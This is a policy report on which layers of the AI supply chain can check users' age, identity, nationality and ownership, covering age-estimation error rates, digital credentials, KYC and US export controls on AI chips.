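# Which layer of the AI supply chain can enforce checks on users' age, identity and nationality

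## The layers of the AI supply chain and the steps of a user check

In a user check, a company establishes a fact about the person or organisation using its product, then grants, limits or refuses service accordingly. Shops check age before they sell alcohol, banks check the identity of new customers, and exporters check who their buyers are and who owns them. Governments have been extending such duties to online services and AI, but have not settled who should carry them. *Assigning Responsibility for Age Assurance* (Winecoff and Cooper, 2026), a policy brief from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, traces how responsibility for age checks has shifted. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 and Australia's social media law of 2024 put the duty on the services that people use. California's Digital Age Assurance Act places part of it on the companies behind operating systems, and the Texas App Store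 Accountability Act places part on app stores. For AI, the duty could also fall on companies further up the supply chain. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, describes proposals for cloud companies to check the firms that train models and for AI companies to check the people who use them.

All these companies are part of the supply chain between chip factories and users. What a company sells, and to whom, largely determines what it can know about a user.

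### Who sells what to whom

The chip vendor, which designs the processors that train and run AI models, is the layer furthest from the user. Its biggest customers are other companies. In the quarter it reported in November 2026, NVIDIA took $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue from data centers. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a digest of the company's regulatory filing, $60.1 billion of the data center revenue came from hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centers. The other $47.5 billion came from specialised AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises. Chatting with an AI does not make someone a customer of the chip vendor.

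Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud buy chips in bulk and rent them out. The legal term for most of what they sell is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which means servers, storage and chips that the customer operates remotely. Their customers range from AI companies that rent for years to individuals who want one machine for an afternoon.

A model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral, trains models and sells access to them. It may sell through its own chat application, where it knows the user as an account holder, or through an API, an interface through which another firm's software sends requests to the model and receives answers. Some developers also publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without an account with the developer.

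API platforms and resellers buy access to models or computing power and sell it to their own customers. The application is the product the user opens, such as a tutor, a search tool or a companion chatbot. The operating system and the app store sit beneath the application on the user's device, and their providers deal with whoever set up the device. Apple and Google mostly supply both on phones, though Winecoff and Cooper point out that a device, its operating system and its app store can come from three different companies.

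The order is a simplification. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, collected more than 13,000 public documents about 36 large model providers and used a language model to extract business relationships from them. After they dropped organisations that appear only once or twice, 4,520 remained, with 37,472 links between them. They conclude that the structure is more a network than a line, and that firms often occupy several positions in it. For example, Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over a decade, Fortune (2026) reported, while Amazon sells Anthropic's Claude models to businesses through its Bedrock platform. According to secwatch.observer's digest, Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, which would give the chip vendor one of the main sites for downloading open-weight models.

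A company that operates on two layers can combine what it learns about users on each. But access can also pass through several companies, so the one that built the model may never deal with the customer. One link in the data shows ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, using OpenAI's models under a Microsoft Azure licence. In such an arrangement, Microsoft holds the customer file. (Each entry reflects the date of its source document, so this arrangement may have ended.) Cen and colleagues worked from public, mostly English-language pages, and warn that coverage is densest around the large model providers. Small resellers and private deals, which a regulator would most want to see, are therefore the most likely to be missing.

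### What the laws want to know

Six attributes recur in laws and proposals: age, legal identity, nationality, location, corporate ownership and sanctions status.

*Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026) distinguishes two purposes for checking age. One is to block minors from services such as pornography or gambling. The other is to give minors a safer version of a service by default, for instance one without notifications at night. For either purpose, a company usually needs to know only whether the user is over 13, 16 or 18, not their birth date, and it doesn't always need a name. The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), treats age as one attribute of a person's identity, which a company can sometimes establish without learning the rest.

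Legal identity is the name under which a person or company appears in official records. Checks on it follow the example of know your customer (KYC) rules, which require banks to verify who their customers are. In the cloud version that BlueDot describes, a provider would keep records on AI developers and report a customer who used far more computing power than the stated project needs. In the version for AI companies, the check could allow a genuine security firm to use a model to find weaknesses in a bank's software but block an unknown entity in North Korea from doing so. These checks cost money, cause delays and reduce privacy, since they tie a verified name to conversations that may be as intimate as those with a therapist.

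The check on nationality comes from export control law. US export law defines a foreign person, broadly, as anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected individual, and any foreign organisation. A person's location does not affect this status, so a French student in Boston is a foreign person and an American engineer in Shanghai is not. The law can treat the release of controlled technology to the student as an export to France, even though the technology stays in Massachusetts.

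Location is therefore a separate question. Export rules restrict destinations as well as people, and location also decides which country's rules apply. A website that must check ages in some states but not others first has to determine where a visitor is. Websites usually infer this from the IP address, the network address of the visitor's connection. Rescorla and colleagues note that a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a computer elsewhere, changes the location the website infers.

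Corporate ownership matters because a company's place of registration is weak evidence of who controls it. A firm in Singapore may be a subsidiary of a firm that could not lawfully buy the same chips. Sanctions status, meaning whether a government has forbidden dealings with a party, depends on the other facts, and no camera or phone setting can establish it. A company needs a customer's real name before it can check the customer against a sanctions list. The US also treats a business as sanctioned if sanctioned parties own half or more of it, even if the business itself is not on the list.

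### Assessment, signalling, enforcement and binding

Winecoff and Cooper divide an age check into three steps that different companies can perform: assessing the user's age, signaling the result to the company that must act on it, and enforcing the protection or restriction that goes with the result. The assessment can use an identity document, a facial image or a parent's statement, and the error rates of these methods differ considerably. Under the California law, the operating system provider collects a birth date or age when the user sets up an account and sends an age bracket to applications, which act on it. The Texas law requires the app store to establish the user's age category and to hold back a minor's downloads until a parent consents. An application can also perform all three steps itself, or send the user to a specialist age verification company that checks a passport or a selfie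 and returns a yes or a no.

The literature uses several names for these positions. Rescorla and colleagues distinguish an evaluator from an enforcer. ISO/IEC distinguishes an age assurance provider from a relying party, with intermediaries such as credit agencies or mobile networks in between. Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) also consider whether the work happens online, on the device, or through a credential that the user holds. All of them write about age, but the division also applies to the other attributes. For example, a reseller that verifies its customers' nationality and certifies the result to a model developer has assessed and signalled, but has left at least part of the enforcement to the developer.

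A check can go right at every step and still fail if the verified person is not the actual user. Preventing this requires binding, which ISO/IEC defines for age as the property that relates a result "to the correct individual". Engineers also use the word for something weaker. *Authenticator binding*, a term used by NIST, the US standards institute, ties a means of logging in, such as a password, to an account. Logging in then shows that whoever is present can open the account, but not that they are the person whose passport the company once inspected.

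The gap is wide in practice because other people help users get around checks. Rescorla and colleagues cite an Australian poll in which 34% of parents said they would be likely to find a way around the country's social media ban or help their child find one. They argue that to stop such help, a service would have to verify the user's face or another biometric at every use, which would add friction and reduce privacy. When a company holds the account, the user may be any employee, contractor or program that has the key. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that KYC suits a large customer who commits to a long training run, but fits poorly with the large volumes of small requests that software often generates.

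### Four conditions for enforcement

Whether a company at a given layer can enforce a check comes down to four conditions:

1. Contact: it deals with the person or organisation that the rule concerns.
2. Knowledge: it can learn the attribute, by its own assessment or from a signal it has reason to trust.
3. Control: it can refuse or limit service to that party.
4. No easy detour: the party cannot readily get the same thing another way.

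Whether a layer has contact with the party to be checked depends on the rule. A chip vendor has no contact with a teenager using a chatbot, but it deals directly with a data center company that wants ten thousand processors, and under some export rules that company is the party to check. Knowledge is the easiest of the four to get from another layer, since signalling exists for that purpose, but the answer is only as reliable as its binding to the party it describes.

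Control depends partly on how selectively a layer can restrict access. Winecoff and Cooper observe that an operating system or app store can only allow or block a whole application, whereas its developer can switch off one feature and leave the rest. A service also has to refuse anyone whose age it has failed to establish. Otherwise, as Rescorla and colleagues explain, a minor can get in by sending an unreadable photograph.

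Layers meet the detour condition to different degrees, and none meets it perfectly. Rescorla and colleagues conclude that no age check could keep out all minors without also shutting out large numbers of adults, and that regulators generally expect checks to be "highly effective" rather than perfect. How easily a check can be avoided also depends on the user. A locked-down phone may stop a twelve-year-old but do little to stop a teenager with a desktop computer and administrator rights. Ansari rated twenty ways of governing AI models in use and found that the commercial technology for fifteen was already in production, but that none was adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. A second person rated only seven of the twenty, but the reason for this result is hard to dispute: a provider's check cannot stop someone who does not need the provider, including anyone who runs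 an open-weight model on their own machine.

### One message, layer by layer

Suppose a 15-year-old uses her phone to message a companion app, a chatbot that plays a friend or partner. The firm behind the app has no model of its own, so it forwards her message to a model developer's API. The developer runs the model on servers it rents from a cloud provider, which bought the servers' chips from a chip vendor. This arrangement is common.

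| Layer | What the company there can see | What it could block |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system and app store | The device account, with any birth date entered at set-up, and the apps on the phone | The whole app, on this device |
| Application | Her login, the age she stated, her payment method if she has one, her past conversations | Her account, one feature or one kind of conversation |
| Model developer's API | The app maker's API key, the text of each request, any user label the app maker adds | One reply, or the key and with it every user of the app |
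| Cloud provider | The model developer's account, its bills and its use of the servers | The developer's servers, and with them every app that depends on the model there |
| Chip vendor | Chip serial numbers and the name of the buyer | Later sales and support to that buyer |

Only the companies in the top two rows have contact with the girl. The app maker has the most precise control, because it could end the romantic role-play and still allow homework help, but on its own it may know only the age she typed in. If a parent set up the phone and entered her true birth date, the operating system provider may have more reliable information, and it can send the app her age bracket. Together they come close to meeting the conditions. She could still avoid the check by opening the same service in a browser on a desktop computer, where the app store has no part in the transaction, or by moving to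 another companion app that doesn't ask her age.

Even this arrangement can fail at the binding step. Suppose a 15-year-old uses a phone that was her father's and still runs under his account. She gets the adult version of the app, even though the provider assessed her father's age correctly, the signal reached the app intact, and the app obeyed it.

The model developer receives the text of users' messages, which can contain strong hints of age, such as a girl mentioning her school year. It could have the model answer more cautiously when such hints appear. But Rescorla and colleagues note that behaviour cannot establish a user's age on first contact. Unless the app maker labels its users, the developer also cannot tell whether the next message under the same key comes from the girl or from a 40-year-old man. Cancelling the key, the developer's surest sanction, would cut off both of them.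 The cloud provider could block the girl only by cutting off the model developer, and the chip vendor cannot block her at all.

The ranking of the layers depends on what is being checked. Suppose the authorities want to know whether the app maker belongs to a sanctioned owner. The girl's phone account is then irrelevant. The model developer is in direct contact with the app maker, which pays it every month, so it can demand ownership records and withdraw the app maker's API key. Withdrawing the key would harm no innocent customers except the app's users. The app store also has a contract with the app maker and could remove the app from sale. The cloud provider's customer is the model developer, so the cloud provider may have no record of the app maker.

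## How age, identity and nationality are established, and how often the result is wrong

A company at any layer can act only on what it knows about the user, and every method of finding out produces some wrong answers. An age check can pass a minor as an adult or challenge an adult as a possible minor. A stricter setting usually passes fewer minors but challenges more adults. Identity and nationality checks can also err in both directions, but researchers have measured age checks far more thoroughly.

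### Birth dates and documents

The cheapest method is self-declaration, in which the user types a birth date or ticks a box and the service accepts it as true. It collects very little data, but anyone can pass by giving a false answer. In January 2025 Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, listed the methods it considers capable of being highly effective and ruled out self-declaration (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining facial age estimation*).

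At the other extreme, the user photographs a passport, driving licence or identity card and takes a live selfie. Software checks that the document looks genuine and is still valid, and reads the name and birth date from it. Many passports also contain a chip holding the same data with the issuing government's digital signature, which is much harder to forge than print. A face-matching algorithm then compares the selfie with the photo on the document, to check that the document belongs to the user.

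Companies can be strict about which documents they accept. Anthropic, for example, excludes photocopies, mobile driving licences and temporary paper IDs (*Identity verification on Claude*). Face matching can also reject the document's owner or accept someone who looks similar. The best matching algorithms now perform about equally well on the established benchmarks, but *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that performance still differs between demographic groups.

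### Estimating age from a face

Facial age estimation needs no document and doesn't identify anyone. A detector finds the face in the picture, and a liveness check looks for signs that a real person is in front of the camera. A neural network trained on photos of people of known age then estimates the person's age. The service can delete the picture straight away.

Because age estimates are imprecise, services set a challenge age above the legal limit. With a limit of 18 and a challenge age of 25, anyone estimated to be 25 or older passes, and everyone else has to prove their age another way.

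NIST runs the largest public test. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on about eleven million photographs that they have never seen. The photographs come from visa applications in Mexico, US immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), the first report in the current series, found that the best mean error on the visa photos had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1. NIST has kept the test open since then, and an updated edition covers 33 algorithms. Their mean errors for 18- to 24-year-olds in the immigration-office photos ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years.

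Enforcement depends on how often an algorithm estimates a teenager's age at 25 or more, which is hard to tell from its mean error. The table gives NIST's results for five of the algorithms on the immigration-office photos.

| Algorithm | 17-year-olds passed at challenge age 25 | 17-year-olds passed at 28 | Adults sent to a second check at 25 | Adults sent to a second check at 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
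| Idemia 002 | 1.9% | 0.7% | 14.0% | 19.4% |
| Regula 000 | 2.4% | 0.5% | 12.6% | 19.0% |
| Yoti 003 | 6.7% | 1.9% | 9.2% | 15.2% |
| Unissey 001 | 19.1% | 6.4% | 9.1% | 15.5% |
| Hzailu 001 | 52.2% | 26.3% | 4.8% | 10.7% |

A law that requires only "facial age estimation" requires very little, since one product passes 2% of 17-year-olds and another passes half of them. The pass rate also depends on the minor's age. At a challenge age of 25, Regula's algorithm passed 0.1% of 14-year-olds and 2.4% of 17-year-olds.

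The adult figures would be much worse for a service with young users. NIST gives every year of age from 18 to 71 equal weight, so 18- to 24-year-olds make up only 13% of its adults. A challenge age of 25 is meant to send nearly all of that age group to the second check, so a chatbot popular with university students would send a large share of its customers there.

Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest false positive rate at a challenge age of 25 was 1.7%, plus or minus 1.0, as of May 2026. NIST probably calculates this figure differently from those in the table, so it is not evidence that algorithms have improved or worsened. Which algorithm is best depends on the measure. According to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*, an algorithm that the US company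 ROC submitted in February 2026 had the lowest mean error for South Asian women and for West Africans of both sexes, but ranked 25th on false positives among 17- to 22-year-olds.

NIST ran the six algorithms from its first report on one man's daily self-portraits, taken over a decade. Rijo reports that even the steadiest algorithm's estimates varied from day to day with a standard deviation of more than two years, and that all six overestimated his age by around five years. A 17-year-old who fails a check may therefore pass on another day, unless the service limits attempts. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) reports that using an earlier photo of the same person at a known age cut the mean error of one Idemia algorithm from 3.0 years to 2.0. But the service then has to keep a photo of each user, which gives up much of the privacy of facial age estimation.

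### Results at the limits of 13 and 16

NIST's main results concern the limit of 18. Australia needed to know about lower ages, because its social media law sets the limit at 16. The government funded a trial that assessed more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, according to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. For facial estimation, the testers used school students and mystery shoppers, and collected roughly 28,000 image tests. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D Age Estimation* (2025) gives these results for a limit of 16, apparently with no margin added:

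| True age | Treated as 16 or over |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% |
| 13 | 38% |
| 14 | 59% |
| 15 | 73% |
| 16 | 86% |
| 17 | 91% |
| 18 | 98% |
| 19 | 94% |
| 20 | 96% |
| 21 and over | 99% |

These results are pooled from six providers; the testers excluded two others for consistently poor performance. The share who pass rises by only 13 percentage points between the ages of 15 and 16, where the law changes, as expected from software with a mean error of two to three years. The trial's report calls it a "fundamental misunderstanding" to expect age estimation to enforce an exact limit. It recommends a buffer of two or three years, with a second check for people whose estimated age falls inside it.

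The text of the trial report makes the results look better than its tables do. The text says that 11- and 12-year-olds were reliably rejected at a limit of 13, but the table shows that 47% of 11-year-olds and 63% of 12-year-olds passed. At a limit of 16, the text puts the share of 16-year-olds wrongly refused at 8.5%, but the table puts it at 13.9%. The Free Speech Union, a campaign group that opposes the Australian ban, complains that the trial had only one peer reviewer, whom the trial team appointed. The group has an interest in the matter, but an independent reviewer might well have caught these contradictions.

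A buffer reduces the number of children who pass, but it also stops some people who are old enough from passing on the estimate alone. If a service with a limit of 16 accepts only people whose estimated age is 19 or more, most 16- to 18-year-olds need a second check, and many of them have no driving licence or bank account to prove their age with. Ofcom has noted that current techniques separate adults from under-18s reasonably well, but that far fewer products can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old.

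### Differences between groups

Error rates vary by sex and by region of birth, which NIST uses as a stand-in for ethnicity. In the updated NIST edition, 30 of the 33 algorithms passed girls aged 14 to 17 as 25 or over more often than boys of the same ages. Regula's algorithm, one of the most accurate overall, passed 7% of 17-year-old women born in East Africa but only 0.3% of men of the same age and origin. The worst case was an older algorithm from Neurotechnology, which passed 84% of 17-year-old men born in West Africa but only 6% of those born in Eastern Europe. Minors whose age is overestimated get less protection, and adults whose age is underestimated have to produce documents more often.

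The Australian testers found a mean error of 2.55 years for the lightest third of the skin-tone scale and 3.01 for the darkest. They judged this acceptable under the four-fifths rule, a US employment standard that they adapted to allow any group between 80% and 125% of the average. This is a weak test because two groups can have similar mean errors while the software overestimates one group's ages and underestimates the other's, and only the overestimated group's minors would get in. Elsewhere in the same document, the testers report more false positives among people with darker skin. They also acknowledge that their samples of First Nations users were too small to show whether the software works as well for them.

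### Inference from records and behaviour

Other companies often know the user's age already. In the UK only adults can take out a credit card, so a service can ask the issuer to confirm that a card is valid and conclude that the holder is at least 18. With open banking, the user logs in to their bank and allows it to confirm that they are an adult. British mobile operators remove the adult-content filter from a phone number only after the customer has shown that they are 18, so a service can ask the operator whether the filter is off. Ofcom's list includes all of these methods, as well as age estimation from an email address, which checks whether the address has been used with businesses that mostly serve adults, such as lenders or utilities.

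These checks are quick because they reuse work that a bank or mobile operator has already done. But they check the account holder, so a child who uses a parent's card or a phone on a parent's contract gets the parent's result.

A service can also infer age from behaviour. It trains a model on the usage patterns of accounts whose owners' ages it knows, then applies the model to everyone else. The signals may include hours of activity, topics of conversation or the ages of the user's contacts. OpenAI's age prediction for ChatGPT works this way. Snap's system does too, according to a correction in the Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A Main Report*, which had first described it as biometric. The user doesn't have to do anything, but the service has to observe them for some time before it can make a useful estimate. Independent error rates are scarce, because an outside tester would need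 the private histories of thousands of people of known age.

### A worked example with a million users

The meaning of an error rate depends on the share of users who are minors. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, 10% of whom are minors, and its test catches 95% of minors and wrongly flags 8% of adults.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
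| Adults | 72,000 | 828,000 | 900,000 |
| All users | 167,000 | 833,000 | 1,000,000 |

The test misses 5,000 minors and flags 72,000 adults. Adults make up 43% of everyone flagged, even though the test classifies 92% of adults correctly, because there are nine adults for every minor. If only 1% of users were minors, as might be true of accounting software, the same test would flag 79,200 adults and 9,500 minors, so adults would make up 89% of those flagged. For a game where 40% of players were minors, adults would make up 11%.

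How serious it is to wrongly flag 72,000 adults depends on what the service does next. If it only switches them to a more cautious mode until they object, the harm is small. If it locks them out until they show a document, and one in ten has no document it accepts, 7,200 adults lose access, which is more than the number of minors the test missed.

The rarer the attribute, the larger the share of matches that are false. Suppose 100 of the million users are on a sanctions list. A name search finds all of them, but also flags the 0.5% of other users who share a name with someone on the list. The company then has about 5,100 matches to investigate, 98% of which are false. Banks employ large numbers of people to clear such alerts, but a company that sells $20 subscriptions would struggle to afford that.

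### Proving "over 18" without a name

A government office or bank verifies a person once and issues a digital credential, which is a signed digital document held in an app on their phone. The person can then prove individual facts from it to many services.

The simpler technique is selective disclosure. The issuer combines each fact in the credential, such as the name, the birth date or "over 18", with its own long random number and computes a hash of the two. A hash is a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original. The issuer then signs the list of fingerprints. When a website requests proof of age, the phone sends the signed list, the "over 18" entry and that entry's random number. The website recomputes the fingerprint, finds it in the list and checks the signature. This proves that the user is over 18 without revealing the other entries. Without the random numbers,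 the website could discover the user's birth date by computing the fingerprint of each of the roughly 40,000 plausible dates and seeing which one matched.

With selective disclosure, the phone sends the same signed list every time, so two websites that compare records can tell that they had the same visitor. One remedy is to issue credentials in batches and use each one once. Another is for the phone to send a zero-knowledge proof instead of the signed list. This is a mathematical proof that the user holds a credential with a valid signature from this issuer and that the birth date in it is at least 18 years ago. The proof convinces the website if both claims are true, has a negligible chance of doing so if either is false, and reveals nothing else about the user.

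It is possible to prove that you know something without revealing it, as a classic example shows. Anna has a red ball and a green ball, and wants to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ without telling him which is which. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, swaps them or not, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, her friend is convinced that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which one is red. Credential proofs replace the rounds of questions with algebra, so the phone can send everything in one message.

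An anonymous credential is only as accurate as the check behind it, and the Age Assurance Technology Trial considers facial age estimates too uncertain to put into one. The user also still has to give somebody more precise information first than the credential reveals, as Winecoff and Cooper note about age brackets.

Anonymity also makes sharing harder to detect. If a website cannot tell whether two proofs come from the same credential, it cannot detect that a thousand people are sharing one. Designers respond by locking the credential's secret key inside one phone and requiring a fingerprint or face scan to use the key. One Click Group, a vendor in the Australian trial, ties its tokens to the device and uses facial recognition with a liveness check to tie the age to the user. To share such a credential, its owner would have to hand over the phone, or at least be present.

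### Why nationality and ownership are harder

Age is relatively easy to check because it is partly visible in a person's face, almost every identity document states it, and someone who is over 18 today will still be over 18 next year. Nationality and corporate ownership lack most of these advantages.

The French student in Boston is a foreign person under US export law but may well have an American bank card and phone number and a Massachusetts driving licence, all of which point to the United States. The same kinds of evidence point to China for the American engineer in Shanghai. Location and payment data show where someone lives and banks, which is what some rules depend on, but they don't show citizenship. Inferring citizenship from a name or a face would be unreliable and discriminatory.

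A passport is much better evidence, but it doesn't settle every case. A French passport doesn't show whether its holder is a US permanent resident, whom the law doesn't count as a foreign person, so the company would also need to see the residence card. People with two citizenships can choose which passport to show. Many Americans have no passport, and a birth certificate has no photo to compare with a selfie. A person's status can also change from one day to the next if they naturalise.

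For companies, the difficult attribute to establish is beneficial ownership, meaning who ultimately owns or controls the business. A registration number doesn't identify these people, and Anthropic's list of what an organisation needs for verification includes its name, address and registration number but not its owners. To find them, a checker has to look up the shareholders, then the shareholders of any company among them, and so on, often through several countries. Some of those countries keep no public register, and others publish whatever the company declares. In March 2025 the US Treasury dropped its requirement for companies formed in the United States to report their owners.

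Small differences in ownership can decide whether a firm counts as sanctioned. Suppose a sanctioned businessman owns 50% of a holding company, which owns 50% of the firm that wants to buy computing power. His economic interest in the firm is only a quarter, but the US treats the holding company as sanctioned because he owns half of it, and treats the firm as sanctioned for the same reason. If he sells 1% of the holding company to a cousin, the rule no longer applies automatically, though he may have as much influence as before. A checker using last year's register would miss the sale, and one who sees only the firm's direct shareholders would not find the businessman at all.

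### Borrowed accounts and forged evidence

Binding fails when families share tablets, older siblings take selfies for younger ones, or people sell accounts that have already passed a check. In the example of a million users, the test missed 5,000 minors. If one in ten of the 95,000 it caught got an adult to pass the check for them, another 9,500 would get in, and better binding would then keep out more minors than a better algorithm.

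A service can ask for a new selfie when an account moves to another device, or at random intervals, rather than checking the user's face at every use. It then has to keep something to compare the new selfie with.

People can try to defeat the assessment itself with forgeries. They can alter a document image or generate one with an AI model. They can also hold a photo, screen or mask in front of the camera (a presentation attack) or feed artificial video to the software in place of the camera's picture (an injection attack). Liveness checks deal mainly with presentation attacks. Guarding against injection attacks requires assurance that the picture came from a real camera on a device nobody has tampered with. Fake company papers are a separate problem because a camera cannot test whether they are real.

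The accuracy figures above leave most of this out, because NIST tests the estimation software on genuine photographs and excludes disguises, cosmetics and presentation attacks. Its error rates therefore describe honest users. The Australian testers found that vendors were working on defences against spoofing and injection. The evidence on documents is less reassuring. In early 2026 Biometric Update reported on a US Department of Homeland Security test under a headline calling most document validation "disastrously ineffective". Reading the signed chip in a passport avoids much of that weakness, but users need a passport with a chip and a phone that can read it.

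### Adults without documents, and documents that leak

Some adults can't pass a document check because they have no document. The Age Assurance Technology Trial names First Nations and Torres Strait Islander people, newly arrived migrants and younger users as less likely to hold official ID. A digital credential doesn't help someone who lacks the document needed to get it. Other adults have a document that the service refuses, such as the paper licence that some authorities issue until the plastic card arrives.

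Facial estimation is meant to let people without ID show their age, and it usually works for a 45-year-old without a passport. It is least reliable for the people who most need it. An 18-year-old falls inside the buffer around the age limit however good the software is, and so still has to show a document. First Nations users are less likely to hold ID and are less well represented in the photos that developers train on. To avoid shutting people out, a service has to offer several methods, including one with a human reviewer, but each additional method gives people another way to cheat.

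People who do have documents run a different risk, because the copies they submit can be stolen. Users can't change their face or date of birth the way they can change a stolen password. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers had breached a customer-service contractor and might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which the users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age. A few months earlier Tea, an app on which women exchange warnings about men they date, had lost some 13,000 selfies and ID photos from its verification process.

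The usual reply is that a service doesn't need to keep the data, or even receive it. Software can estimate age on the user's phone, as two vendors in the Australian trial did. A specialist verifier can delete the document image as soon as it answers, and a credential can supply the same answer without a new document check. Arlazarov (2026) argues in *Data breaches make the case for minimizing identity data in KYC* that breaches strengthen the case for such designs. The reply is largely convincing for age, since the service needs only one fact.

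Users depend on companies to delete age-check data as promised, but there is pressure to keep it. Biometric Update's *Private effective age verification is possible Australia Age Assurance Technology Trial* reported that some vendors in the Australian trial were building tools that would let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had verified their age. Winecoff and Cooper warn of mission creep, in which a system built for age checks is later used for advertising, profiling or fraud detection. Users may also need the deleted evidence to appeal against a wrong result.

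Checks on identity, nationality and ownership leave less room for data minimisation than checks on age. A cloud provider has to screen its customers' names again whenever a sanctions list changes. If a regulator later asks whom it served, it has to identify the customers, not just confirm that they were verified. It therefore has to keep the records and protect them.

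## Chip vendors and checks on the buyer and location of hardware

A chip vendor has far fewer customers than a chatbot company, and each spends far more, so the vendor can afford to investigate who owns a buyer and whether the buyer's story makes sense. Before a sale, it can check the buyer, the declared end user (the organisation that is supposed to use the chips) and the destination country. After the sale, it may also be able to check where the chips are. US export controls depend on these checks to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

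### Why a chip cannot identify who is sending it work

An AI chip is usually a GPU (graphics processing unit), which receives instructions and numbers from its server and returns other numbers. When the 15-year-old with the companion app sends a message, the model developer's software turns her words into numbers and usually batches them with other people's requests to use the chip more efficiently. Her login, if the developer has it, stays in a database on another machine, and nothing that reaches the chip identifies her or distinguishes a permitted customer from a sanctioned one.

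GPUs record data that can reveal what kind of work they are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the counters in Nvidia's H100, which track arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic to other chips and power use. Software that combined power, network and utilisation data recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, though nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work. But the readings would be much the same whether a sanctioned company or a university trained the model.

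Each advanced chip also contains a unique cryptographic key that can be used to verify which chip it is. This process, called attestation, identifies the chip but not the person using it. Engineers have also proposed chips that run only while they hold a valid signed licence. The licence would most naturally name the data centre's operator, who would still have to check the customers. Ansari reports an estimate that these controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

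### An export licence check

Suppose a foreign data centre company orders 2,000 advanced GPUs from an American server maker. The check then runs roughly as follows:

1. The exporter classifies the product. The chip's performance decides which control number applies, and therefore which destinations and buyers need a licence.
2. The exporter finds out where the chips are going, and where the buyer and its ultimate parent company have their headquarters.
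3. It screens everyone in the transaction against government lists. These include the Treasury's sanctions lists and the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled goods.
4. It asks what the chips are for and compares the answer with the buyer's business. A small biology laboratory that orders enough chips for a large cloud provider should have to explain why.
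5. If the sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls on civilian goods with military uses. Other agencies review the application too. Under a "presumption of denial" it will normally fail, while under "case-by-case review" the agencies weigh the particular sale.
6. Before shipment, the exporter files the details electronically and receives a transaction number. Auditors can later compare the filing with the licence, the carrier's records and the warehouse's inventory.

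*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that chip exporters mostly collect a customer's name, address, incorporation date, declared affiliations and financial statements, and only sometimes compare these with a business registry. For high-risk sales, it recommends also collecting the customer's ownership structure, the names of its directors and major shareholders, and the address where the chips will run.

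The vendor may not deal with the final customer. Nvidia sells some chips directly, but many pass through server makers such as Dell and Super Micro, then one of a few large distributors, then one of many small resellers. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert them. Knowledge has a broad meaning here, because a red flag in a transaction creates a duty to ask questions, and a company cannot protect itself by telling sales staff to avoid the subject. A vendor that sees no red flags can still sell to a distributor in good faith and never learn where the chips went.

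Foreign resellers are also liable under US law, because the controls continue to apply to the goods after export. BIS can fine them from Washington, but a criminal trial requires an arrest and often an extradition. Tracing the chips would also require company records that a foreign firm has little reason to hand over.

Ownership also complicates checks at this layer. The controls cover foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies as well as sales to China. But *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US officials worried in June 2026 that a gap in the rules had let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries. The government issued new guidance to close the gap.

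### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

Until 15 January 2026, applications to sell chips like Nvidia's H200 to China faced a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced this with case-by-case review for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, provided the exporter meets a list of conditions.

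The chip must fall below two performance limits. Its total processing performance (TPP) must be under 21,000. TPP is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. The chip's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data to and from memory, must be under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The same calculation for two other chips, from their makers' published specifications, shows where the limits fall:

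| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Eligible for case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | No |

The rule also caps total exports of a chip to China and Macau at 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States since the chip went on sale there, so the cap rises as American sales grow. The exporter has to show that the sale would not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American customers.

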